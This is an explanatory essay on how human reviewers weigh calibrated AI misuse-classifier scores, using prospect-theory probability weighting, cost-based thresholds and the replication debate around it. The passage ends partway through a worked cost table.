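# Probability weighting and calibrated misuse scores: how human reviewers act on AI misuse flags

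## What does a calibrated misuse score tell the person reviewing a flag?

AI companies and online platforms use classifiers, programs trained to sort content into categories, to check what their users type, upload and generate. When a classifier detects signs that a user, conversation or file may break the rules, it raises a misuse flag, often with a misuse score between 0 and 1 that is higher when misuse looks more likely. Software handles some flags automatically, but many go to a person, who decides whether to close the flag, pass it to a specialist, shut the account or tell the police.

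A reviewer deciding whether to act on a flag is making a choice under risk. Prospect theory, one of the best-known accounts of such choices, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If reviewers do the same, they could make wrong decisions even when a classifier's scores are exactly right. No known study has measured this effect in misuse reviewers, so the evidence has to come from other settings. To apply that evidence, we first need to know what the score means and what a reviewer should do with it.

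### From classifier to action

In an imaginary flagged conversation, a ChatGPT user asks where office workers on a certain street usually park, complains at length about a former manager, and a few messages later asks what sentence an assault carries. The user may be writing a crime novel, venting after a bad week, or planning an assault.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a trained reviewer reads a flagged exchange along with the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses human reviewers because, it says, automated systems can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The same document lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, among the company's automated detection tools. Cases also come from user reports,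 according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

The reviewer can dismiss the flag or lower its priority. If the reviewer finds a bannable offence, OpenAI disables the account and may ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. Unclear or more serious cases get a longer investigation and an overall risk rating based on structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI also reviews appeals from users.

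Reviewers have less discretion over child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company's human experts review content only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. The company reports every instance, requests as well as uploads, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports, and immediately bans the account. A reviewer who confirms the material has in effect chosen the penalty too, so nearly all the uncertainty lies in that one judgement. Attempts to find abusive material through ChatGPT can now also bring lighter penalties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists a warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause, with longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities for people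 who persist.

The warnings arrived together with a new image classifier, which OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier scans images that hash matching cannot find because nobody has catalogued them, and it "assigns a score to guide human reviewers" at the partner companies that use it (Technopolis News, *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings*, 2026). *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) lists prioritising cases and filtering uploads among the uses of this type of classifier. It adds that organisations need performance data to decide where to set detection thresholds and when to bring in human review.

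A score is not much use without reviewers to act on it. ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety software, argues in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that a detection signal has to lead to trained reviewers, a record of each decision and a reliable route for reports to NCMEC. OpenAI approves an organisation to use the classifier only if it can review flagged content and report it.

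### What the number means

OpenAI's general moderation service gives developers a score for each category of harm, such as harassment or violence. In its guide to the service, OpenAI defines the score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains content in that category. This confidence need not match how often inputs with that score actually contain such content. For example, a classifier could give a score of 0.8 to a group of items of which only a third are misuse, and still generally give higher scores to items that are more likely to be misuse.

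A calibrated score can be read as a probability because, among items scored *p*, a share *p* are misuse. Of 1,000 flags scored 0.2, about 200 are misuse and about 800 are not, though chance alone would typically move the count by a dozen or so either way. The score does not show which flags are the 200, so a reviewer who opens one of the 1,000 and finds an innocent conversation has not found a classifier error.

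OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the model's scores as calibrated, but it describes the event behind the probability in two ways. In one passage the score reflects the likelihood that content matches the detected category, and in another the probability that content violates the relevant policies. These probabilities can differ. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of a single frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. That score is reasonable as a probability that the frame depicts violence, but it could be far too high as a probability that somebody is misusing the service, since war films are legal and most platforms allow stills from them. The guide also warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag merely because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to help with. A reviewer who reads 0.8 therefore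 has to know which event the score refers to. From here on, a calibrated misuse score means one calibrated to misuse, the event the reviewer has to judge.

Calibration is also different from the ability to rank. Suppose a classifier gives three flags calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and an engineer halves every score. The classifier still separates bad from good equally well because the order is the same, but anyone who reads the new scores as probabilities will underestimate the chance of misuse. Conversely, if 1% of all conversations are misuse, a program that gives every conversation 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two of them apart. Evidence for one property is therefore poor evidence for the other. The 2024 announcement charts its gains across languages in AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model separates unsafe examples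 from safe ones and would not change if every score were halved.

The base rate is the share of all items in a stream that are misuse. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misuse. Recall is the share of all misuse that the classifier flags. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are misuse, and a classifier flags 400 uploads, of which 80 are misuse, then the base rate is 0.1%, precision is 20% and recall is 80%. When scores are calibrated, precision should be close to the average score of the flagged items, which gives a company a quick check on its queue.

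Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same classifier runs on a platform where only 10 uploads in 100,000 are misuse, and it still catches 80% of them and still falsely flags about 0.3% of innocent uploads, it flags 8 bad items and about 320 innocent ones. Its precision has fallen from 20% to about 2.4%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. If those flags carried a score of 0.2, that score is now about eight times too high. ROOST credits OpenAI's documentation for the image classifier with explaining this sort of large gap between precision on a test set and precision on live traffic.

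Calibration can also worsen when the model changes. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, an announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, said that calibration should let thresholds set on one model work very similarly on the next. But in its current developer guide, OpenAI says that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration over time.

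### How high is high enough?

Even a perfectly calibrated 0.2 does not settle what to do. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost.

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting on an innocent item (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing misuse (a false negative), and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the probability of misuse is $p$, acting goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Not acting goes wrong with probability $p$, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

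$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p > t$, where

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

This $t$ is the cost-based threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a company has to decide how many times worse one mistake is than the other but does not need to put a monetary value on either.

Whether a reviewer should act on the thousand flags scored 0.2 depends on how bad each kind of error is, even when the scores are correct. If missing misuse is nine times as bad as acting on an innocent user, the threshold for acting is 1/(1+9), or 10%. If the less serious error counts as one unit of harm, acting on all thousand flags does 800 units of harm (800 innocent people, one unit each) and dismissing them all does 1,800 (200 missed cases, nine units each), so the reviewer should act. If acting on an innocent user is instead nine times as bad as missing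 misuse, the threshold is 9/(9+1), or 90%. Acting then does 7,200 units of harm and dismissing does 200, so the reviewer should dismiss the flags.

These ratios are invented, but mistaken actions do differ in how much harm they cause. A wrongful 24-hour pause is an annoyance, while a wrongful report to the police could do lasting damage to someone's life. One queue may therefore need a different threshold for each action. A strict policy does not set these thresholds either. OpenAI writes of "zero tolerance" for people who use its tools to assist in violence, but that rule covers what happens after a reviewer finds a violation, not how sure the reviewer must be to find one.

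Escalation lets the reviewer get more information before choosing whether to act or dismiss. Suppose a wrongful action counts as a loss of one unit, a missed case as nine, and a deeper investigation as half a unit, and that the investigation always finds the truth. Escalating is then better than dismissing when $9p$ exceeds 0.5, or when $p$ is above about 5.6%, and better than acting when $1-p$ exceeds 0.5, or when $p$ is below 50%. The reviewer should therefore escalate any flag between 5.6% and 50%. These two thresholds replace the single one at 10%, and a reviewer can misjudge either. Real investigations are fallible, which makes escalation less valuable and narrows the range in which it is the best choice.

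The reviewer also reads the conversation, so the probability in these formulas should be the score updated on what the reviewer finds there. A score of 0.2 means odds of one to four. If the reviewer then notices something three times as common in misuse as in innocent conversations, the odds become three to four and the probability rises to about 43%. Reaching a 90% threshold from 0.2 would take new evidence 36 times as common in misuse as in innocent conversations. If the classifier has already taken a threatening sentence into account, a reviewer who raises the probability because of that sentence counts it twice. A calibrated score therefore gives the reviewer a starting point, which is how often flags like this one are misuse before anyone has looked at what the classifier could not see.

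### Where a person meets the number

Companies put scores to three different uses, and human psychology does not enter all of them in the same way.

One use of a score is to order the review queue. Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers, assigns images and videos a review priority, and a higher priority means the item is more likely to be abuse material. For this use, the scores only need to rank items well, since reviewers would see the same items in the same order if every score were halved or squared.

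A score can also trigger an action automatically. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block some ChatGPT responses with no reviewer involved. Calibration matters here because a program compares the score with a fixed cut-off, so a score that is too low lets harmful content through. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that when content got past the block, the classifier had usually underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. But the program does not treat a probability of 0.05 as larger or smaller than it is, as a human reviewer might. The person who chose the cut-off may have misjudged small probabilities, but that is a single decision, which colleagues can check against the formula above.

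The remaining use of the score is to inform a person's judgement about a particular flag, and it is the only use where the score is obviously subject to human probability weighting. OpenAI's developer guide points towards this use. It suggests the scores for human-review queues and advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". *Build with child safety in mind* adds that reviewers should understand the limits of any automated system. It is harder to establish how often reviewers see a number. OpenAI's description of its own review process doesn't specify whether the person reading a flagged conversation sees 0.2, a word such as "medium", or nothing beyond the flag. Even if the score is hidden, a flag's place near the top of a sorted queue could suggest to the reviewer that the score is high.

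When reviewers see the score, the formula assumes that 5% influences them as 5%. If a calibrated flag scores 0.05, the threshold for action is 10%, and nothing in the conversation shifts the odds, the reviewer should leave the user alone. But a reviewer can believe the 5%, know the threshold, and still feel that the chance of letting a dangerous person go is much larger than one in twenty. That reviewer may act against the user even though the score is correct.

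## What is probability weighting, and how large is it?

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *Prospect Theory*, a paper based largely on people's answers to pairs of simple choices. In one pair, the first choice was between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a typical family's monthly income at the time, and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four out of five of the 95 people asked took the certain 3,000. The second choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% of the same people chose the chance of 4,000.

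Either answer is sensible on its own, but the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If someone values winning $x$ at $v(x)$ and multiplies that value by the probability of winning, then preferring the certain 3,000 means that $v(3000) > 0.8\,v(4000)$. Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 means that $0.2\,v(4000) > 0.25\,v(3000)$, which simplifies to $0.8\,v(4000) > v(3000)$. No way of valuing money satisfies both inequalities, so caution about large sums can't be the whole explanation.

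Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people multiply the value by a decision weight $w(p)$ instead of by $p$ itself. The two choices are then compatible as long as

$$\frac{w(0.8)}{w(1)} < \frac{v(3000)}{v(4000)} < \frac{w(0.2)}{w(0.25)}.$$

In both choices, the larger prize is four-fifths as likely as the smaller one. The inequality holds if $w$ falls by a larger fraction when $p$ drops from certainty to 80% than when $p$ drops from 25% to 20%. This is called the certainty effect. Probability weighting is the more general term for a $w$ that doesn't rise in proportion to $p$.

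### The 1992 curve

The 1979 paper sketched the shape of $w$ but gave no equation for it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied one:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When γ is 1, the denominator is 1 and the weight equals the probability. As γ falls below 1, the curve bends into an inverted S, so small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

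The 1992 theory also covers gambles with many outcomes by applying $w$ to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least 50 dollars. A reviewer who dismisses a flag risks only one loss, a missed case, so the weight on that loss is $w(p)$.

To estimate γ, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Over three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student a series of gambles, such as a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars. It listed seven sure amounts next to each gamble, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down where the student switched. The screen showed each gamble's probabilities and expected value, so the students didn't have to estimate any probabilities. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

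Putting those two values into the formula gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Decision weight for losses (γ = 0.69) | Decision weight for gains (γ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 18.6% |
| 25% | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| 50% | 45.4% | 42.1% |
| 75% | 62.6% | 56.8% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 71.2% |
| 95% | 85.0% | 79.3% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 91.2% |

The losses column fits a reviewer who sees a correct decision as normal and a mistake as a loss, while the gains column may be closer for one who sees each offender caught as a win. The two columns are similar. For losses, the weight is higher than the probability up to about 38% and lower above that. The curve is fairly flat in the middle, so raising the probability from 25% to 75% adds only 33 points of weight.

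The first and last rows, for 1% and 99%, fall outside the range of 5% to 95% in which Tversky and Kahneman describe their formula as a reasonably good approximation. In their data, the median student would accept a certain loss of 3 dollars to avoid a 1% chance of losing 200 dollars, and a certain loss of 14 dollars to avoid a 1% chance of losing 400. Under their model, doubling the possible loss should only double the amount a person would give up to avoid it. Here the amount more than quadrupled, so no single weight for 1% can explain both answers. Tversky and Kahneman write that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". A reviewer who sees a score of 0.01 could therefore be alarmed by it or ignore it, and the formula is little help in predicting which.

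### Believing 5% and acting on 11%

Researchers infer decision weights from choices between gambles. The 11.1% in the table means that the students chose as if a 5% event had an 11.1% chance of happening, though they may still have believed the chance was 5%. Testing whether reviewers understand their scores therefore can't rule out probability weighting, because a reviewer could pass the test and still act as if 5% were 11%.

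The weight also doesn't translate directly into how much people will pay. The median student accepted a sure loss of 8 dollars to avoid a 5% chance of losing 100. That is more than the expected loss of 5 dollars, but less than the 11 dollars that a weight of 11% might suggest. The difference comes from how people value money. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that how bad a loss feels grows as the loss to the power 0.88, so losing 100 dollars feels only about 9 times as bad as losing 8, which implies a weight of about one ninth, or 11%. If the feeling grew in proportion to the loss, the same choice would imply a weight of only 8%. The 11% therefore depends partly on an estimate of how graduate students felt about losing money. Nobody has made the equivalent estimate for how reviewers feel about missed misuse or wrongful bans.

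The source of the uncertainty may also affect the weighting. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people would rather bet on uncertain events in their own area of expertise than on matched chance events, and they suggest that different domains may need different weighting functions. A classifier's score comes from neither a chance process nor the reviewer's own expertise, so it could need its own weighting function.

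### Other formulas for the curve

The 1992 formula was chiefly a convenient fit to the data. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different one from assumptions about what people prefer:

$$w(p)=\exp\left(-\beta\,(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Prelec's main assumption extends the kind of pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979. Suppose someone likes a certain 10,000 dollars exactly as much as a one-in-two chance of 30,000, and likes a one-in-two chance of 10,000 exactly as much as a one-in-six chance of 30,000. For that person, raising the prize from 10,000 to 30,000 makes up for either drop in the chance of winning. Prelec assumes that if the person had to win each gamble twice in a row, or any number of times in a row, new prizes that restored the first indifference would also restore the second.

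The parameter α sets the curvature. If α and β are both 1, there is no distortion. As α approaches 0, the curve flattens until all probabilities between 0 and 1 get nearly the same weight. Raising β lowers the whole curve. When β is 1, the curve always crosses the line of no distortion at 1/e, or about 37%, and its slope there equals α.

Prelec's formula and the 1992 formula give nearly the same weight to a score of 0.05. With β at 1 and α at 0.65, the α value Prelec uses to illustrate small probabilities, Prelec's formula gives a stated 5% a weight of 13.0%, against 13.2% in the gains column above. But for a probability of one in a thousand, Prelec's formula gives 3.0%, about twice the 1.4% from the 1992 formula. That probability is well below any that Tversky and Kahneman tested, and a stream with very little misuse can produce many scores in that range. Under Prelec's formula, going from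 one chance in a million to two raises the weight by only about 20%, which fits the intuition that the two are hardly different.

A third version uses log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$:

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}=\gamma\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\delta$$

The distortion is a straight line on this scale. Its slope γ describes how sharply a person distinguishes one probability from another, and δ raises or lowers all the weights together. Gonzalez and Wu (1999), in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, interpret δ as how attractive someone finds gambling. For losses, δ would naturally correspond to how threatening someone finds a risk. Two reviewers could then distinguish a 5% flag from a 20% flag equally well, while one is more alarmed by both.

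Values of γ from the two formulas aren't interchangeable. With γ at 0.69 and δ at 1, the log-odds formula leaves a 50% chance at 50%, while the 1992 formula reduces it to 45.4%.

### How well does the pattern hold up?

The general pattern is very well established. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, says that researchers have replicated prospect theory's main predictions in "dozens, possibly hundreds of studies". *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020), one of the largest direct tests, put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the items, although some effects were weaker than in the original. This is strong evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size, because many different curves would produce the same answers.

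Low stakes don't seem to explain the pattern either. Tversky and Kahneman's students received 25 dollars whatever they chose, which might have made them careless. But the two also describe an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which master's students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. These students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value, on average. Some of that excess may come from asking for selling prices, which tend to be higher than people's choices would imply.

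The method of questioning can greatly affect how people value a gamble. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared a list of choices like the one in the 1992 experiment with another standard way to measure what a gamble is worth to someone. Switching between the two changed people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk from the gamble. A reviewer makes a single decision to act, dismiss or escalate, with no list of sure amounts to compare, so the task resembles neither procedure.

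People also differ a great deal. In the 1992 experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern, which for losses means paying too much to avoid unlikely ones and gambling to avoid likely ones. The other three mostly gambled when losses were unlikely, the opposite of what the average curve predicts. Individual answers were also noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between the prices students gave for the same gamble in different sessions.

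Gonzalez and Wu fitted the log-odds formula separately to each of ten people and found slopes from about 0.15, which is nearly flat, to about 0.9, which is close to no distortion. In *Estimating Cumulative Prospect Theory Parameters from an International Survey*, Rieger, Wang and Hens (2017) used answers from 53 countries and found that probability weighting also varied with gender, economic conditions and culture.

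0.69 is therefore a reasonable first guess for the average of a large group, but a poor one for any particular reviewer. A real team would probably include some people who barely distort probabilities, and perhaps a few who dismiss small risks too readily.

### Why would people weight probabilities this way?

Researchers agree much more about the pattern than about its cause. The cause matters here because the different explanations lead to different predictions about people who work with scores professionally.

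Tversky and Kahneman attribute probability weighting to diminishing sensitivity. People treat impossibility and certainty as natural boundaries, and a change in probability matters less to them the further it is from either one. Going from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, feels like a bigger step than going from 30% to 40%. If this is simply how people respond to probabilities, training in statistics shouldn't change a reviewer's responses much. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to weight probabilities linearly, although other researchers have seen the distortion fade with experience.

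*How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) accepts this explanation but adds more boundaries. It argues that people sort probabilities into categories that depend on the context, and that these categories also act as reference points. A review tool that labels scores as low, medium or high might then create boundaries of its own. If "high" starts at 0.7, the step from 0.69 to 0.71 could matter more to a reviewer than the step from 0.60 to 0.65.

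Another family of explanations starts from noise in the mind's handling of numbers. In a simple version, a person reads a stated probability as its log-odds plus some random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The person also has a rough expectation of what probabilities tend to look like, centred on log-odds of $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is a weighted average of the noisy reading and the expectation:

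$$\text{estimate} = \gamma \times \text{reading} + (1-\gamma)\,\mu, \qquad \gamma=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Averaged over many readings, this is exactly the log-odds line given earlier, with $\ln\delta=(1-\gamma)\mu$. More noise lowers γ, which flattens the line. The distortion is then a sensible response to one's own imprecision.

Enke and Graeber (2023) give a related account, summarised by Oprea, in which people who are unsure whether they have worked out a value correctly shift their answer towards a default. Enke and Graeber asked participants how likely it was that their own choices were not the best available, and linked this uncertainty to probability weighting and to mistakes in updating beliefs. If they are right, an unsure reviewer could misweight the score and then update too little on what the conversation adds.

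The noise explanation implies that a reviewer who reads scores carefully and often should distort them less than one who is tired or rushed. Any remaining distortion pulls scores towards what the reviewer has come to expect, which need not be near the middle of the scale. A reviewer whose flags mostly score around 0.03 might therefore underweight a score of 0.05, whereas prospect theory, with its fixed curve, predicts overweighting.

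Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, question whether the distortion is an error. They point out that the experimenter usually knows the probabilities exactly, while the person choosing may doubt the experimenter's sincerity or their own grasp of the rules. Someone who has to learn probabilities from experience has even better reasons for caution. If an event happens once in 1,000 times, a record of 100 observations will almost always contain either no cases or one, suggesting a probability of either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high. Estimates for common events have much smaller relative errors, so a cautious person would leave the most room for error on rare ones. Peters and colleagues show that a person who only assumes a wider spread of outcomes than the experimenter does, with the centre slightly shifted, will produce a curve very similar to the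 1992 one.

Misuse reviewers have good reason for this sort of doubt, since a score can become miscalibrated when the base rate or the model changes. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that a score of 0.05 is accurate and a 10% chance that the classifier has broken down and the true figure is 50%. The reviewer should then use a probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. That is close to the 11.1% in the table, even though the reviewer is not biased. But doubt alone doesn't justify a higher number. If the true figure is as likely to be 3% as 7%, the expected rate of misuse is still 5%.

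A company could tell this kind of caution apart from probability weighting by asking the reviewer how many of 100 such flags are misuse. The cautious reviewer would say nine or ten, and the reviewer described by prospect theory would say five. Caution should also fade if the company shows reviewers a good record of calibration, but there is no reason to expect the effect of a fixed weighting curve to fade.

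Oprea argues that probability weighting has little to do with risk. In his experiment, each gamble consisted of 100 boxes, some of which contained money. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant received the average of all 100. If 90 boxes held $25 each and the other ten were empty, the lottery gave a 90% chance of $25, but the mirror paid exactly $22.50, so valuing it at any other amount was a mistake.

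The 184 online participants in the main experiment overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and the pattern was about 97% as strong as in the lotteries. Participants who showed it strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other. The pattern was also stronger in participants who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or said they had paid little attention. Making the arithmetic easier, by using four boxes instead of 100, hardly weakened it. Oprea concludes that people use rough shortcuts when a value is hard to work out, whether or not risk is involved.

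This would be fairly good news for a company with well-trained reviewers. When Oprea repeated the experiment with university students, more intensive training and five times the stakes, the pattern was substantially weaker in both versions, though it didn't disappear. But a reviewer with a long queue and a quota may have little time to weigh each flag carefully.

The experiment has drawn strong criticism. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants gave very noisy answers, and in this design noise can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks values at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is far too high when ten boxes are full and far too low when 90 are. According to Banki and colleagues,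 the participants who probably understood the task valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. A further critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on ten.

Oprea has replied that some of the criticism is aimed at claims the original paper never made, and that the critics' medians are fragile and unrepresentative. Simonsohn (2025) defends the medians in *“Complexity” 2*. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea adds that the original paper doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour, and that the open question is what the theory describes.

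The critics have the stronger case on the mirrors. If more than half of the subjects think 90 full boxes are worth less than ten, we can't learn much from their answers about how people weigh anything. Both sides find the usual pattern in the lottery results. A trained reviewer is presumably more like the quarter of participants who understood the task than like the rest. If Banki and colleagues are right about that quarter, a reviewer can understand a score of 0.05 and still give it too much weight.

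## How would probability weighting change a reviewer's decisions?

If missing misuse is nine times as bad as acting against an innocent user, a reviewer should dismiss a flag scored 0.05. Counting the harm of acting against an innocent user as 1, the expected harm is 0.45 if the reviewer dismisses the flag and 0.95 if the reviewer acts on it.

Suppose the reviewer weights probabilities as the median student did in the 1992 experiment and sees both mistakes as losses. The 5% probability then gets a weight of 11.1%, and the 95% probability gets 85.0%. The weighted loss is about 1.00 for dismissing the flag and 0.85 for acting on it, so the reviewer acts.

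The thresholds in this section are calculations, which assume that a reviewer facing a flag behaves like a graduate student facing a gamble.

### Where the threshold goes

If both mistakes count as losses, the reviewer acts when

$$w(p)\,C_{FN} > w(1-p)\,C_{FP}.$$

The denominator of the 1992 function is the same for $p$ as for $1-p$, so it cancels when we divide one weight by the other:

$$\frac{w(p)}{w(1-p)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

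The reviewer therefore acts when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \left(\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

When γ is 1, this is the cost-based threshold written as odds. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses that form for radiologists deciding whether a patient has a disease. The log-odds version of the weighting curve gives the same rule as the 1992 function if δ is 1.

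With γ at 0.69, the exponent $1/\gamma$ is about 1.45. A correct threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which this exponent changes to about 1 to 24, or 4.0%. A correct threshold of 90% rises to 96.0%. A threshold of 50% does not change, because odds of 1 to 1 stay the same under any exponent.

So the distorted reviewer acts as if a miss were 24 times as bad as a false alarm, when the company thinks it is nine times as bad. From one type of decision, we couldn't tell this reviewer apart from someone who doesn't distort probabilities but worries more about misses. A second type would help, because the worrier acts too readily everywhere, whereas the distorted reviewer acts too readily when the correct threshold is low and too reluctantly when it is high. The distorted reviewer could therefore escalate too many flags and close too few accounts.

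Both 4.0% and 96.0% lie just outside the range in which Tversky and Kahneman trust their formula, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its exact size.

### How much do the other assumptions matter?

A simpler rule is to act when $w(p)$ exceeds the correct threshold $t$. This would describe a reviewer who weights the score and then compares it with the company's cut-off. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, where they treat $w(p)$ as the probability a person perceives. The simpler rule moves a 10% threshold to 4.2% and a 90% threshold to 97.4%. It also moves a 50% threshold to about 57%, because it ignores the weight on the other mistake.

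Distortion is more plausible when the company describes the harms and leaves the reviewer to balance them than when it sets a simple written cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, a reviewer can see that 5% is below it without weighing anything.

The value function matters more. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, a loss nine times as large feels only about 6.9 times as bad. If reviewers feel harms to users the same way, the exponent in the threshold formula changes from $1/\gamma$ to $0.88/\gamma$, and the thresholds become 5.7% and 94.3%. This diminishing sensitivity to the size of the harm undoes part of the shift caused by probability weighting, and would undo all of it if the value function's exponent equaled $\gamma$.

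Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, arrive at the same ratio of exponents in a model of choices between two gambles. Their starting values, taken from a survey of earlier estimates, are 0.5 for probability and 0.65 for value. Both are well below the 1992 figures, but their ratio is almost the same (0.77 against 0.78) and would put the 10% threshold at 5.4%. The ratio may therefore be easier to guess than either parameter, although these values describe gambles over winnings.

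Ackermann and Landy also tested whether people's own weighting functions predict where they set a threshold. They measured each person's function with gambles, then asked the same people to say which of two places on a screen contained a faint target, while varying the probability of each place and the reward for a correct answer. People favoured the more likely or better-paid place less than they should have, and their thresholds were not close to the ones their weighting functions implied. Overall, though, the distorted probabilities and values predicted behaviour better than the true ones when used to calculate how much each person stood to gain by shifting the threshold. This supports using weighting functions to predict the direction of a reviewer's errors, but it is also a reason not to take 4.0% literally.

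One participant never reached the detection task because they had calculated the expected value of each gamble, something a reviewer with a calculator could also do.

### What if a correct ban feels like a gain?

So far we have counted a correct decision as normal and a mistake as a loss. A reviewer might instead count each offender caught as a win and each offender missed as the absence of a win. This makes no difference to an undistorted reviewer, because the best decision stays the same when we measure costs from a different baseline (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Acting on real misuse is still nine units better than dismissing it, and acting on an innocent user is still one unit worse than dismissing the flag.

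In prospect theory the baseline matters a great deal, because losses count for more than gains. The median student in 1992 would accept an even chance of losing 25 dollars only if the other side of the gamble paid at least 61. Tversky and Kahneman estimate that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. If we leave out the curvature of the value function, the reviewer who sees a correct ban as a gain acts when

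$$9\,w^{+}(p) > 2.25\,w^{-}(1-p),$$

where $w^{+}$ is the curve for gains and $w^{-}$ the curve for losses. The threshold comes out at 10.6%, almost exactly where it should be. Overweighting the small chance of a catch makes the reviewer too eager, and fear of a wrongful ban makes the reviewer too cautious, and at these costs the two roughly cancel.

The two effects don't cancel at other thresholds. A correct threshold of 50% rises to about 79%, and one of 90% rises to 98.8%, because both effects discourage action at those levels.

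| Correct threshold | Both mistakes are losses | Inflated score compared with threshold | Both are losses, with value exponent 0.88 | Correct ban is a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 50% | 79% |
| 90% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 98.8% |

Mixed cases lie in between. If the reviewer feels half of the nine units as a gain from catching misuse and half as a loss from missing it, the 10% threshold falls to 5.8%.

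Counting the same harm twice is an accounting error that also looks like probability weighting. Elkan warns that it's easy to measure different outcomes from different baselines without noticing. For example, a reviewer might count a catch as nine units gained and a miss as nine units lost. That reviewer's threshold would be one in 19, or 5.3%, even if they didn't distort probabilities.

### What would the distortion cost?

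A shifted threshold does harm only when some flags score between the right threshold and the shifted one. Suppose a reviewer has a queue of 10,000 flags with calibrated scores and must dismiss or escalate each flag knowing only its score. Missing misuse does nine units of harm, escalating an innocent user's flag does one, and a correct decision does none.

| Score | Flags | Actual misuse | Cost of dismissing all | Cost of escalating all |
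|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 540 | 5,940 |
| 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 1,080 | 1,880 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 450 | 4,050 | 1,050 |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 4,050 | 50 |

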